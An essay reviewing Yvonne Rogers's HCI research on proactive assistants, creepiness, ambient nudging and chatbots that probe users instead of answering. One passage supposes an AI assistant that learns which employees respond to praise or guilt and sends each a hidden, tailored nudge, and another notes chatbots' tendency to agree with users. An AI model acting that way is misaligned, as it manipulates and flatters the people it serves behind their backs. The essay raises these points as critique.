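A different objection to Rogers is that much useful technology should go unnoticed. Tolmie, Pycock and colleagues argued this in *Unremarkable Computing* in 2002, four years before her paper. One of the team took part in the domestic life of five households over a year, typically spending several weeks with each, and found that families relied on routines to get everyone fed, dressed and out of the door without discussing it each time.

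Two neighbours, whom the researchers call Christine and Louise, walked to school together at three o'clock to collect their children. Whoever left first knocked on the other's door and walked on without waiting for an answer. One afternoon Christine half opened the door, didn't look to see who was there, and went back to what she was doing before following Louise up the street. They had never discussed the arrangement. At any other hour the knock would have meant something else, and Christine's response might have been rude.

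In another house, a translator was working downstairs when an alarm clock went off in a child's bedroom at seven. She gave no sign of hearing it, and a little later she finished her section of text, drank her coffee and called up to the children. The alarm was loud and the family depended on it, but it was so routine that nobody remarked on it. Tolmie and colleagues call this being "invisible in use". They think it comes from how people fit a thing into their routines, so a designer cannot produce it by making the device smaller or quieter.

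The study gives some support to both sides. A door that recorded every caller would have added nothing to Louise's knock, but a designer who hadn't watched the two women could easily have built one. That fits Rogers's complaint about inference. But Tolmie and colleagues also warn that a system could disrupt a routine by making people stop and describe it while they are doing it. A device designed to provoke reflection would therefore get in the way at ten to nine on a school morning.

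How much attention a device demands is separate from who decides what it does. An alarm clock is noisy but rings when someone in the family has set it, while a silent thermostat that works out its own schedule takes a decision away from them. Rogers's argument about initiative can therefore hold even if she is wrong to prefer excitement to calm. She comes close to accepting this herself, since she wanted to keep Weiser's idea of computers that appear when people need them and disappear when they don't.

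### Assistants that speak first

Rogers later worked on proactive systems herself. *Building Proactive Voice Assistants* (Miksik, Munasinghe et al., 2020) proposes that the next generation of voice assistants should be able to start conversations. Rogers was the only co-author from UCL; the others did the work at Emotech Labs in Britain. In the paper's opening illustration, a device tells a man, unprompted, that he has a meeting in 30 minutes. The subtitle, *When and How (not) to Interact*, suggests the team expected such a device to be unwelcome at times.

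She then co-authored *May I Interrupt?* (Reicherts, Zargham and colleagues, 2021), which reports an online survey. Participants rated eight scenarios in which a smart speaker took the initiative. The team found the ratings "surprisingly positive", although participants also commented on privacy, their own agency and the possibility that a speaker might interfere with what they were doing, especially when other people were present.

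The following year, Rogers co-authored *Understanding Circumstances for Desirable Proactive Behaviour of Voice Assistants* (Zargham, Reicherts and colleagues, 2022), which looked more closely at when people would want this. The researchers drew storyboards of an assistant taking the initiative in various everyday and social situations, and interviewed 15 participants about them. Many saw benefits, for example when something was urgent or critical, but they worried about interruptions to social activities.

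They called the problem "the proactivity dilemma". Part of the difficulty is that a smart speaker can avoid interrupting a dinner party only if it can detect one. The room illustrated by Miksik and colleagues contains a camera and a 360-degree microphone array. People who want an assistant that chooses better times to interrupt may have to let it monitor them more, and participants in *May I Interrupt?* had raised concerns about both privacy and interference.

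These results count against the blanket claim that people dislike machines that take the initiative. They are weaker evidence of what living with one is like, because a scenario shows a single interruption and a speaker's owner has to put up with all of them. Interviews with 15 people can reveal a range of reasons but not how common each one is. Other teams have studied people living with speakers. *Understanding User Perceptions of Proactive Smart Speakers* (2021) reports a three-week field study with 13 participants and a modified Google Home. In *Hello There! Is Now a Good Time to Talk?*, Cha, Kim and colleagues studied 40 dormitory residents for a week to learn when a speaker may interrupt.

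A meeting reminder also leaves Dan to decide whether to go. Nearly all of Rogers's objections in 2006 were to systems that would make such decisions for him. Approval of a talking diary is no evidence that he would welcome such a system.

### An agent that books a trip

An AI agent is software that carries out multi-step tasks by using other programs, such as search engines and payment systems. Suppose Nadia, who lives in London, has an agent that can read her diary and pay with her card. A meeting in Edinburgh appears in her diary for two o'clock on a Friday. Nadia has always bought the cheapest ticket, so the agent buys a non-refundable return for that day.

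The agent's inference was sensible, but the ticket is wrong. When Nadia saw that the meeting fell on a Friday, she realised she could stay with her brother until Sunday. The agent could not have found this plan in her diary or past bookings, because she hadn't made it yet. She would have had the chance to make it if she had planned the trip herself.

Having the agent ask for approval before it pays would have saved her this time, but after forty correct bookings she may well press the button without reading the details, much as Bainbridge's operators could fill in a log without taking in the numbers. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's paper to office work in which agents do the job and a person watches in case something goes wrong.

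Reading everything carefully adds work of its own. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well. If Nadia compares all the fares again before approving one, she saves little effort over booking the ticket herself.

It would be better for the agent to start by asking the few questions that only she can answer: whether she has to come back the same day, who is paying, and how likely the meeting is to move. The software can then compare several hundred fares without her, just as Rogers was happy for software to manage a scientist's data. It should show her the ticket's conditions along with the price, and wait for her decision before doing anything she can't undo. In Shneiderman's terms, this would be high automation with high human control.

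Even three questions would be too many for a journey that Nadia makes every Tuesday. She could give the agent a standing instruction, as a family sets an alarm clock, and hear from it only when the train or the price changes. She keeps the initiative because she chose the rule, even if she rarely thinks about it.

Breakdowns are harder to design for. If the railway cancels her train a week ahead, Nadia has time to work out an alternative, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they were not under time pressure. But if it cancels the last train on the night and the agent finds nothing, she is on the platform without knowing whether her ticket is valid by another route. If she had booked the trip herself, she might have remembered a later train from a different station.

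Bainbridge's remedies for industrial plants would help Nadia a little, though less than a travel company that answers the telephone at eleven at night. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, so the agent should tell Nadia at once that it has no solution. She also wanted essential information to be permanently available, so Nadia should be able to read the itinerary and the ticket rules without the agent. Her third suggestion was that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, but few travellers will book every tenth journey by hand to stay in practice, and it would be odd to ask them to.

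## Deployment: creepiness, nudging and tests in everyday settings

A system can leave every decision to its users and still make them uneasy or steer them without their noticing. Rogers has worked on both problems. She has also long argued that researchers should study a new technology where people would use it, because they may not see either problem in a laboratory.

### What makes a technology creepy

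In her 2022 commentary on human-centred AI, Rogers wrote about "the creeping creepiness of AI", a phrase that Guest quotes. A year earlier, she was part of a team of seven that developed a questionnaire to measure creepiness. Their paper, *Creepy Technology* (Woźniak, Karolus and colleagues, 2021), describes creepiness as an innate, hard-to-define feeling of unease. "Creeping" probably refers to the spread of such technology, since the team thought people were increasingly likely to meet it in everyday life.

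Their examples include face recognition in shops, where software can estimate a customer's gender, race, age and emotional state, and record how long they look at something. They also mention voice assistants, driverless cars, and a chatbot whose maker built it from past conversations with a friend who had died, and worried that it might be creepy.

The team ran ten focus groups to find out what creepiness consists of. In the first two, eight people tried out two commercial wristbands, a shoe sole that counted steps, and a prototype that used electrodes to display their muscle activity. People found the electrodes the creepiest, so the team showed them to 24 more people, half of them younger adults and half roughly in their seventies. From these discussions and earlier research, the team identified three components of creepiness and wrote statements to measure each one.

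| Component | What it means | A statement from the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Implied malice | The design suggests bad intentions | "The design of this system is unethical." |
| Undesirability | The thing seems out of place | "The system looks bizarre to me." |
| Unpredictability | The user can't tell what it will do, or can't control it | "I don't know what the purpose of the system is." |

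People rate eight such statements from 1 to 7. The three components count equally, and the total runs from 9 to 63. To test the questionnaire, the team showed 100 people one of two videos of somebody logging in to a computer. Typing a password scored 22 on average, and wearing a headset that recognised the user's brain waves scored 35. Giving the middle answer to every statement would produce a score of 36, so the headset was creepier than a keyboard but not very creepy overall. More than half of the difference came from undesirability. Implied malice, which covers suspicion of the designer, differed by only two points out of a possible 18.

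The questionnaire suits wearable devices. Two of its eight statements are about feeling uneasy or being laughed at in public, which make little sense for a shop's camera. A camera that looks like any other security camera also "looks as expected", which lowers the score further. A low score would therefore be little help in judging the face-recognition systems that the team mentions at the start of the paper.

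A simpler account fits those systems better. *What makes AI creepy* (2020), a blog post from Jisc, a British body that provides digital services to colleges and universities, ties creepiness to whether a system is always on and whether its purpose has limits. A smart speaker is always on and could be doing anything, so people wonder what else it is doing. A grammar checker is also always on, but it has only one purpose. Someone who asks software to translate a text decides what to disclose and when. Jisc adds that tasks close to our human identity, such as recognising faces or emotions, make the feeling stronger. A camera that reads shoppers' emotions all day meets all of these criteria, but shoppers will find it creepy only if they know about it.

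### Creepiness, privacy harm and manipulation

Things people don't know about can still harm them. If a clothes shop hid a camera in a smoke alarm, guessed each customer's mood, and sold the results along with the names on their payment cards, every customer would lose some privacy even though nobody felt uneasy.

The same shop then buys a mannequin whose head turns to follow people around the room. Customers may find it very creepy, although it runs on a motion sensor and stores nothing about them. On its website, the shop puts "only two left" beside a coat when the warehouse holds several hundred. The notice manipulates people by giving them a false reason to decide quickly. It needs no personal data and looks too ordinary to bother anyone.

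Woźniak and colleagues distinguish creepiness from privacy, and recommend a different questionnaire to researchers whose main concern is privacy. They also point to earlier studies in which people willingly used technology they found creepy. In their own test, how creepy people found the login method had almost no correlation with how useful they thought it would be.

They want designers to use the questionnaire early, so that a product does not put people off before they have tried it. That is reasonable for a medical sensor that looks frightening but is harmless. But unease is sometimes the only warning a user gets. A company could use the same questionnaire to choose a friendlier case for a microphone that records everything, which would lower the score without stopping the recording. As a safeguard, people could rate the product before and after being told exactly what it does. If the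 score jumps after the explanation, the pleasant design had kept them from noticing something that makes them uneasy.

The team accepts that creepiness can be useful, for instance in art meant to provoke. In *Leveraging Creepiness to Facilitate Ethical Design*, Stawarz, Burrows and Ramirez Gomez tried creepiness as a design method. They held a preliminary workshop with ten participants, using deliberately creepy designs that made unwanted features explicit. Their approach is closer to the provocative technology that Rogers asked for in 2006.

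### What designers are responsible for

Rogers raised the question of her own profession's blame in May 2021 at CHI, the main HCI conference, on a panel with Margot Brereton, Paul Dourish, Jodi Forlizzi and Patrick Olivier. In the panel's abstract, *The dark side of interaction design* (Rogers, Brereton et al., 2021), they asked what part HCI researchers had played in the rise of digital addiction, digital persuasion, data exploitation and dark patterns, which are interfaces that trick people into choices they would not otherwise make.

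They proposed to discuss "what we have unleashed", which puts designers and researchers among those responsible. They wanted to examine how "stickiness", the quality that keeps people coming back to a product, arose, and how users might gain control over the data companies collect from them. They also put forward an alternative agenda of fairer, more ethically grounded and more transparent design. The abstract is an announcement of the debate, so it raises these questions without answering them.

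There is a good case for the "we". HCI researchers spent decades learning how to make tasks easy, and designers can use the same knowledge to make a subscription quick to start and tiresome to cancel. But designers seldom decide how their employer makes money. If a company sells advertising by the minute, a designer who refuses to keep people on its app longer may lose the job to someone who agrees. In 2008, *Being Human* urged HCI researchers to help make regulation, which would bind the employer as well.

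Rogers had a stake in the matter because she had recommended persuasive technology in 2006, and by 2010 she and her colleagues had built a persuasive installation and tested it on people at work.

### Why test in the wild

An in-the-wild study examines a technology in the everyday setting where people would use it. Such studies are slow and expensive, and the strongest evidence against them came from two Danish researchers, Kjeldskov and Skov. In *Was it Worth the Hassle?* (2014), they look back on an experiment they published in 2004, in which nurses tried out a handheld patient record. They ran two evaluations with six nurses each, one on a working hospital ward and the other in a laboratory they furnished with beds and corridors, where hired actors played the patients.

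Kjeldskov and Skov asked in their title whether going into the field was worth the hassle. They found 36 usability problems in the laboratory, using 34 hours of staff time, and 23 on the ward, using 65 hours. Only one problem turned up on the ward alone, while 14 turned up only in the laboratory, including nine serious problems and a critical one.

Rogers and several colleagues replied in 2007 with *Why It's Worth the Hassle*. They had designed a mobile device for students doing scientific fieldwork. When the team tested it outdoors, the students did not use it as expected. The team redesigned the device substantially, and it worked much better in a second field study.

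The two results are compatible. The Danish team counted faults in a device that nurses had agreed to try, and a well-furnished laboratory is an efficient place to find faults. Rogers's team learned what people did with a device when they were busy with something else. In *Research in the Wild* (2017), Rogers and Paul Marshall describe an approach in which researchers build something new, put it into an everyday setting and see how people respond. Researchers cannot easily learn this in a laboratory, because participants know they have come to use the device.

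In *Evaluating Ambient Displays in the Wild*, for example, Messeter and Molenaar describe a display they designed for a bus station in Cape Town. It was a plastic cylinder of lights that turned from green through yellow and orange to red as a bus approached, then blue when it arrived. They developed it with five commuters in a mock station in a laboratory. In November 2011 they put it in the real station for a week and told nobody what it was for.

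The conductors worked out what the lights meant before most of the passengers did. They had been announcing arrival times from a printed timetable, which annoyed people when the bus was late. By the second day they were using the lights to announce where the bus was. By the fourth they had stopped giving times, and regular passengers were explaining the colours to strangers. The laboratory sessions could not have shown this, because the focus group included only commuters, not conductors.

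The week-long trial also illustrates the limits of field studies. Passengers seemed less frustrated, but Messeter and Molenaar could not tell how much of this was due to the lights and how much to the conductors no longer promising a time. A second station without lights, where conductors also stopped giving times, would have helped to separate the two effects. The researchers interviewed only 20 commuters, at one station on one route. The display was also not yet automatic. A researcher on the bus kept in touch with two assistants, who changed the colours by hand.

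Observing natural behaviour also raises an ethical problem. The researchers filmed the waiting room with the bus company's permission. To avoid attracting attention, they put the camera on the far side of the room and covered its recording light. A passenger who discovered this might well have found it creepy. Telling passengers about the camera would have made the study more transparent, but it might have changed how they behaved.

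Researchers have tried to combine some of the benefits of laboratory and field studies. Kjeldskov and Skov describe a laboratory street with recorded traffic noise and obstacles projected on the floor, and a trial in which 30 police officers used a notification system for four months. After reviewing ten years of debate, they thought researchers should now ask when and how to go into the field, rather than whether to. They recommended that field studies go beyond usability, take place truly in the wild and last longer. That advice also applies to studies of creepiness. Woźniak and colleagues measured first impressions, mostly online, and say they don't know how well their questionnaire would work in long-term studies. People who find a voice assistant unsettling at first may get used to it over time, whether or not their unease was justified.

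### The stairs study

In *Ambient influence*, Rogers, Hazlewood and colleagues (2010) tested whether displays built into a workplace could nudge people choosing between the stairs and the lift. A nudge makes people more likely to choose one option without taking the others away.

The displays were installed in the Jennie Lee building at the Open University in Milton Keynes. Twinkling lights in the carpet were meant to lure people as they chose between the stairs and the lift. An installation of balloons called "Clouds" showed how many people were using each route, with grey for the stairs and orange for the lift. Pressure pads around the building counted people, and an electronic display in the entrance showed the figures, according to The Open University's *How ambient displays affect behaviour* (2009).

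A person can follow the trail of lights while thinking about something else, but the balloons influence only someone who looks at them and understands what they represent. Rogers and colleagues wanted both to push people towards the stairs as they decided which way to go and to make them reflect on their own and everyone else's behaviour.

The logs from the building showed a significant change in behaviour, but people said they were not aware of changing it. The team called these findings mixed and discussed whether such displays influence people consciously or unconsciously.

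Both findings could be true without any unconscious influence. Suppose 300 people in a building each make 20 trips between floors a week, and 40 per cent of those 6,000 trips, or 2,400, are by the stairs. If everyone swaps one lift journey a week for the stairs, the number of stair trips rises to 2,700, or 45 per cent. The change would be obvious in the logs, but hardly anybody would remember one extra climb. People might have looked at the balloons, deliberately chosen the stairs, and forgotten by the time a researcher asked.

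It is also possible that a few people changed their behaviour a great deal and the researchers mostly talked to others. The count alone cannot show whether this happened, because a pressure pad records footsteps but not whose they are. Hazlewood and others later wrote about what appears to be the same installation. According to Messeter and Molenaar's summary of that paper, the designers found it hard to decide who the users were, or even what counted as use. For example, it is unclear whether someone who walks across the lights while talking to a colleague is using them.

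Other factors could have affected the numbers. The building was new, and people in a new building are still forming habits. Some of them may also have come to the stairs out of curiosity about the balloons. With a single building, it is hard to separate these effects from the nudge, and a total count cannot show whether the lights or the balloons caused the change.

Lighting designers have since promoted unconscious influence as an advantage. In *Ambient Communication*, Rosenius describes a pulsating stairwell light that draws people away from the lifts, and claims that such lighting can "bypass attentive processing". According to the second part of arc magazine's *Ambient Communication*, six months of interactive stair lighting saved 11,549 lift trips, burned 78,342 extra calories and extended life by 21 days.

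These three figures seem to come from one count of steps. At the article's rates of 0.17 calories and four seconds of life per step, the calorie figure implies about 461,000 steps, which gives the 21 days. The figure for lift trips assumes that every use of the stairs replaces a lift journey, although some of those people would have walked up anyway. Rogers's team at least asked people about their behaviour as well as counting it, and reported that the answers did not match the counts.

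### Influence that people do not notice

The stairs study fits poorly with Rogers's 2006 case for "proactive people". If the lights in the carpet worked without anyone noticing, they were closer to the calm computing she criticised than to the provocative devices she recommended.

In her defence, the installation left people free to choose. The lift still worked, and someone with a heavy box or a bad knee could ignore the lights in the carpet. The system did not try to infer what any individual wanted. Nor did it act in people's place, which was her main objection to proactive systems. The displays were also in plain view, so anyone could ask about them. A dark pattern, such as a false claim that a coat is almost sold out, usually fails once people understand it, whereas people who understand the lights may still be glad to follow them.

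But being free to take the lift is a weak form of control. Shoppers who see the false notice are also free not to buy the coat. To be in charge, people must be able to notice an influence and decide whether to accept it, which they can't do if they don't know their behaviour has changed. Most of them may approve of exercise, but the researchers chose the goal, and the same lights could as easily lead people past the company shop.

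The balloons are easier to reconcile with Rogers's views because they gave people information about their own building. Anyone who found it interesting could act on it, or decide that the stairs were already busy enough. If the balloons produced the change, the study supports her hope that technology can influence people by making them think, but if the lights produced it, the study supports Rosenius.

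Personalised systems make the problem harder. Everyone in the Jennie Lee building saw the same lights, so colleagues could talk about them and complain together. An AI assistant could learn that one employee responds to praise and another to guilt, and send each a different message. Neither would see the other's messages, so they would be unlikely to spot the pattern. The assistant would also have to monitor them closely to learn this, which would bring back the privacy problem that the anonymous pads mostly avoided.

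Researchers could use Rogers's method to test how much it matters that people don't notice the nudge. They could install the lights in two similar buildings and, in one of them, add a sign explaining what the lights are for and who chose the goal. If people take the stairs equally often in both buildings, designers can be open about the lights without weakening their effect. If the effect disappears in the building with the sign, it depended on people not knowing, and a designer who wants to keep people in charge should stop using the lights.

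## AI that asks questions instead of giving answers

Rogers's main proposal for AI relies on openly challenging people with questions, which have to get their attention to have any effect. Lights in a carpet, by contrast, may influence people who never notice them. In her Wheeler Lecture, *Supercharging the human mind with AI*, Rogers (2024) describes "supertools" that would suggest, probe and counter-argue, "daring us to think differently" and helping people overcome barriers to creative leaps.

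An AI system can be reliable and trustworthy without changing how its user thinks. If it always gives a doctor the right diagnosis, it is reliable, but the doctor has not diagnosed anything. Rogers wants the doctor to think better as well. Reliability still matters when the system asks questions, because if it asks why a patient's temperature rose on Tuesday and the temperature did not rise, the doctor will try to explain something that never happened. An AI sparring partner, however, can usefully defend a wrong diagnosis as long as the doctor knows it is meant to do so.

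Most of the research behind the proposal concerns probing, or asking questions that make users examine their own reasoning. Rogers did much of it with Leon Reicherts, then her doctoral student at UCL. The title of their 2020 paper *Do Make Me Think!* reverses a well-known rule of web design, "don't make me think". In a short article about the research, Reicherts suggests that chatbots could question their users instead of answering them, to encourage them to think in new ways.

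### One decision, two assistants

*Thinking Assistants* (2023) gives the instructions for two chatbots used in a laboratory study. Both had to help people decide whether professional success or work-life balance mattered more for their next five years. The asking chatbot could react in fewer than four words, then had to ask one open-ended question and avoid giving information or advice. The advice chatbot had to provide information and ask no follow-up questions.

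Suppose Priya, a nurse, brings a similar decision to each kind of assistant. Her hospital has offered her a job as ward manager, which would pay £3,600 more a year and add five hours to her week.

She asks the answering assistant, "Should I take it?" It replies, "Yes. It pays more, it leads to senior posts, and you could go back to nursing if you disliked it." She asks whether the pay is good for the extra hours. The assistant replies, "You would work 225 extra hours over 45 working weeks, so it comes to about £16 an hour before tax."

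When Priya asks the probing assistant her first question, it replies, "I see. What do you enjoy most about your work now?" She says she likes being with patients. "Got it. How much of that would the new job leave you?" it asks. Priya doesn't know, and realises she should ask the current ward manager.

With the answering assistant, Priya has to check the reasons it gives and notice that they leave out the patients, though she could also skip this and accept the offer. The probing assistant gives her no answer, so she has to supply the facts, work out what matters to her and decide when she has thought enough.

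But the probing assistant would never have told her about the £16. If Priya currently earns £22 an hour, the hospital is offering her less than that for the extra hours, and knowing this would probably help her more than another question. A better assistant would work out the pay and then ask about the patients. Rogers's proposal allows for this, since her list also includes suggesting. Such an assistant would not be hard to build, because a few lines of instructions are enough to make a chatbot ask questions instead of giving advice.

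### What a ready answer does to memory

Rogers's own evidence about devices that supply the answer is mixed. In her Strachey Lecture at Oxford in February 2022, Rogers (2022) described a study in which 28 people walked an unfamiliar route through London. One group used a Google map on a smartphone, which tracked their position, and the other used a printed version. A master's student followed each of them and took notes. A week later, the participants came back to pick out pictures of the route and draw it from memory.

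The people with paper maps checked them often, especially when approaching a junction. The smartphone group looked at the map much less, usually after a turn, to confirm they had gone the right way. The smartphone group later recognised significantly more of the street views. Their drawings had more detail but tended to be a straight line with comments such as "posh houses" and "nice flowers". The paper group drew more crossroads and showed the layout more accurately.

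The phone therefore left people with a poorer mental map but a better memory of what they had walked past. Rogers called it an initial study and said conditions on a real street were hard to control. She treats the result as a trade-off, which seems right, because a phone that asked people at every corner which way was north might have taught them the route better but would have spoiled the walk.

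### Questions about a graph

Rogers, Reicherts and others tested the use of questions on a task where nobody could simply look up the answer. Rogers had worked for years with Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, and the team wanted to help groups of clinicians make sense of complex health data. In the experiment, which she described in the Oxford lecture, teams studied graphs of obesity among men, women, boys and girls in developed and developing countries.

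The teams asked a software agent to show the graphs they wanted. Occasionally the agent offered a hint or asked a question, such as whether they had considered the difference between two variables or what might have caused a sudden spike. One of Rogers's students was actually playing the agent. HCI researchers use this method, called a "Wizard of Oz" study, to try out a system before they build it. The student sent a prompt only when a team had not discussed a pattern and had been silent for at least three seconds.

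Rogers reported that the prompts led teams to produce more hypotheses and focus on the causes behind the curves. After the question about a spike in childhood obesity, one team suggested globalisation and the foods it brought, then computers and PlayStations, then children playing outside less. When the team ran out of ideas, it decided to look at the figures for men and boys. One participant said the questions made people ask why one line was steadier than another, "which wouldn't necessarily happen without this system".

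Rogers gave the direction of the effect in the lecture, but not its size. The effect is also on the number of ideas, many of which could be bad. The PlayStation theory is plausible, but a single graph of childhood obesity can't confirm it. The team's next step, comparing boys with men, was more promising because it could test the theory. If computer games were keeping children indoors, obesity should have risen faster among boys. A stricter experiment would record how often prompted teams made such checks and whether they dropped the explanations that failed.

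The student chose which patterns were worth a question and judged when to ask, and software would have to take over both jobs. Today's language models can write the questions, but timing remains difficult, as it was for Edwards and colleagues' adaptive speech agent. A team that has been silent for three seconds may be stuck and would benefit from a question, or it may be thinking and would be interrupted by one.

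### Voice or screen

The agent spoke in some of these experiments and was a text chatbot in others. Reicherts, Rogers and colleagues seem to have published this work as *It's Good to Talk* (2022), which compares voice and screen-based interaction for tasks where an agent assists. The title suggests that they preferred voice. In the lecture, Rogers discussed the effects of the agent's questions, whether spoken or written, rather than this comparison.

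Spoken and written questions probably affect a team differently. A spoken question reaches the whole team at once, and somebody will probably answer it aloud, which starts the discussion the researchers wanted. A written question is easier to ignore, but people can finish what they are saying before they read it, and they can reread it later.

*Voice Assistant vs. Chatbot* (Rzepka, Berger and Hess, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which 116 participants searched for information using either a voice assistant or a chatbot. Those who used the voice assistant found the exchange more efficient and enjoyable, and reported less mental effort. The size of the advantage depended on how goal-directed the task was.

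That result favours voice for tasks such as looking up a train time, where people are glad to make less effort. It may not apply to probing agents, which are meant to make users think harder. If talking feels easy because people say the first thing that occurs to them, typing might be better for answering probing questions. To find out, researchers would have to compare the quality of the explanations that teams reach by voice and by typing, as well as how much they enjoy the conversation.

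### When a question is worth the time

Answering an AI's questions takes time. Rogers accepts this delay and sometimes wants it, calling it "cognitive slowdown". She told her Oxford audience that developers usually try to make things faster, but that it is sometimes better to slow people down. Her example was phishing emails, which criminals send to trick people into clicking on a harmful link. She said she had fallen for one the week before. She and her colleagues had studied an agent that would ask people whether they were sure before they clicked. Reicherts describes such an interface as helping people examine specific aspects of a suspicious email before they decide.

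An office worker who opens 40 links a day would lose ten minutes a day if the agent took 15 seconds over each, and she would soon answer without thinking. If it asked only about the two most suspicious links, she would lose half a minute. But to pick out those two, the software must already have estimated which emails are dangerous. When a link almost certainly leads to a fake bank website, the software should tell her so or block the link, because asking her to work it out would only add risk.

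A question makes more sense when the worker has information the software lacks. Say she gets an email from a real supplier asking her to pay an invoice into a new bank account. The software may not be able to tell whether the change is genuine, but she may remember that the supplier hadn't mentioned it on the phone that morning. Priya's decision is similar, since only she can say how much she would miss her patients. A system that withholds an answer it has is harder to defend, unless its user is trying to learn.

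Reicherts and Rogers studied ProberBot, a prototype chatbot that questioned people about their decisions to buy and sell shares. Different types of investors tried it and then gave in-depth interviews. They generally found that it supported their thinking, but when they wanted that support depended on the task and what they were doing. For example, someone trying to sell in a falling market may resent questions that someone choosing shares for a pension has time to answer. The interviews are good evidence of when investors would welcome ProberBot, but they can't show whether anyone who used it chose better shares.

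Microsoft Research's *The Future of AI in Knowledge Work* (2025) describes another study, in which 15 office workers tried two prototypes for keeping meetings on track. One showed a live chart of how the conversation related to the meeting's goals. The other asked participants whether they were still discussing what they had met to discuss. The questions were more likely to make a team act, for instance by changing its agenda, because the group had to respond. The chart helped individuals think but did not directly influence what the team did.

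Direct questions could interrupt a good discussion, while people who were confused might overlook the chart. Microsoft Research recommends starting with the chart, which is gentler, and moving to direct questions after a delay that each team can set. This is sensible, but the study had 15 participants, so it is a design suggestion rather than an established rule. The adjustable delay also gives teams some control over when the AI questions them, which Shneiderman would presumably approve of.

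### The Tools for Thought workshop

By 2025 many researchers were working on similar ideas. On 26 April that year, 56 of them met in Yokohama for a workshop on "tools for thought", meaning systems or methods that extend, support or augment thinking. The organisers had accepted 34 papers and portfolios from more than 70 submissions. Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues (2025) brought the results together in *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI*. Rogers is one of the paper's ten authors.

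They draw on the American philosopher John Dewey to explain why a question might help where an answer does not. Dewey thought that reflection begins with perplexity or doubt, and that a person has to put off judgement while looking into the matter. Generative AI tends to produce polished text and to agree with its user, and both make doubt less likely. The user may then feel that they understand something before they have thought about it. A good question can bring the doubt back. By the same reasoning, a company that wants a sparring partner can't just use an ordinary chatbot, because it would have to overcome the chatbot's tendency to agree.

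Tankelevitch and colleagues identify "process-oriented support", a term they take from Zhang and Reicherts, as a common theme. The AI helps with difficulties along the way, so that users reason forward from the problem and solve it themselves. Users who are given a finished answer have to reason backward from it to work out whether it is sound. This increases the risk of over-reliance, which means following a system when it is wrong or when one's own judgement would have been better.

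Asking questions is the most direct way for an AI to support people's thinking, but it can also find structure in a pile of articles or turn speech into a diagram. With these uses, the field returns to external cognition. A prototype called InDecision helps people decide on their criteria by showing them concrete options and varying these to reveal what they care about. Priya might learn more from comparing three imaginary jobs than from an open question about her values.

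Much of the research in the synthesis is prototypes and proposals, but some of the studies it cites measured performance. In 2023 Danry and colleagues reported that people judged the logic of statements more accurately when an AI framed its explanations as questions than when it explained the causes outright. This is closer to the evidence Rogers needs than a count of hypotheses, but the study measured accuracy while people had the AI's help. The students in Kaiser's animation experiment also did well while they had the animation, but not after it was removed.

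The authors acknowledge that it is hard to get people to use such systems. A student may put up with awkward questions to learn, but most workplaces adopt generative AI to get more done. They ask how a system could show that the extra thinking was worth the time, and whether reflection has to be difficult at all, but leave both questions open.

In one workshop study, Ayyappan and Joyner explored a tutor that lets students switch between "Tell me the answer" and "Ask me a question". The switch respects students' wishes and makes clear what kind of help the tutor is offering, but it may work worst for the students who need it most. In another workshop study, by Bo and colleagues, students used AI to find faults in machine-learning code. Those who already understood the problem asked specific, planned questions and did better, while the others asked vaguer questions and followed the AI down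 unproductive paths. Students who don't know what to ask have a strong reason to press "Tell me the answer", especially when a deadline is close.

A teacher could require an attempt before the answer button works, much as schools restrict calculators until children have learned to add. This is harder to justify in an office. An accountant who knows the tax rules and wants one figure does not need a tutor. Khurana and Chilana, whose work the synthesis also covers, think that a mixture of automation and guidance suits people who are new to a task, who are trying to learn, or whose task requires complex or creative judgement. For much other office work, people can reasonably ask for the answer.

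### How questions steer

An assistant that lets users reach their own conclusions can still influence them through its choice of questions. The probing assistant asked Priya what she enjoyed about her present job, which drew her attention to what she would lose. It could have asked, "What would you change if you ran the ward?" She might turn down the new job after the first question and accept it after the second, although the assistant would have advised neither. If it had told her to stay, she could have disagreed, but she probably wouldn't notice that somebody had chosen one question over another.

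Tankelevitch and colleagues cite research in which biased writing assistants shifted their users' views on important issues. Those assistants supplied text, so the finding doesn't show how strongly questions influence people. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning different sets of questions to people facing the same decision and comparing what they decide. If the choice of questions makes a large difference, that would weaken the defence that the user still decides.

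A partial remedy is to ask the opposing question as well. Cheung, another contributor to the workshop, proposes an "ignorant co-learner", a deliberately limited system that might offer conflicting perspectives and point out uncertainties. Priya would then hear both questions and be less likely to mistake one line of questioning for the whole problem, though somebody would still have to decide which perspectives to include.

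It is also unclear whether deliberate reasoning should dominate. *Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) starts from the view that major personal decisions involve emotion and intuition as well as reasoning, and presents a conversational agent that adapts to both. If Priya feels dread whenever she pictures herself running the ward, an assistant that keeps asking for reasons may talk her out of a feeling she ought to take seriously.

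Rogers's "super-ego" is the hardest part of her proposal to defend. In Freud's theory, the super-ego is the part of the mind that holds a person to standards absorbed from parents and society. An AI super-ego would also need standards, and unless the user sets them, they will come from the company that sells the AI or the employer that pays for it. For example, a hospital short of ward managers might want an assistant that asks nurses whether they are being ambitious enough. A sparring partner has less authority, because the user knows that it argues for practice and that they are free to walk away.

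Being able to walk away from an assistant matters more when it is meant to unsettle people. Tankelevitch and colleagues ask what responsibility a system has to support its users emotionally when it deliberately creates uncertainty. If Priya is awake at midnight, worn out by the decision, another counter-argument would do her no good. A super-ego is easier to accept if she writes the rule herself, such as never accepting a job without sleeping on it. The assistant would then remind her of her own standard, and she could change it in the morning.

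## An experiment: recommendations against feedback on people's own reasoning

Priya's probing assistant spoke before she had decided anything. An AI can also wait until someone has written down a plan and then comment on it. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues compared that approach with ordinary recommendations in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), using the same language model for both. Rogers is one of the paper's six authors.

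### Reasoning forward and backward

Suppose a passenger falls ill on a flight and the pilots have to land early. They could reason forward, starting with what the passenger needs, then looking at which airports are within reach, comparing the weather and runways, and choosing one. If a screen shows a recommendation to land at Hanover, they reason backward, starting with that answer and checking the data to see whether Hanover is a good choice.

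Zhang (2025) argues in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* that when a system recommends an answer, its user has to review a proposal they had no part in as well as make the decision. This review takes more effort as the decision gets more complex. The pilots he interviewed said they would not trust an AI blindly, but they also refused to check every recommendation it made.

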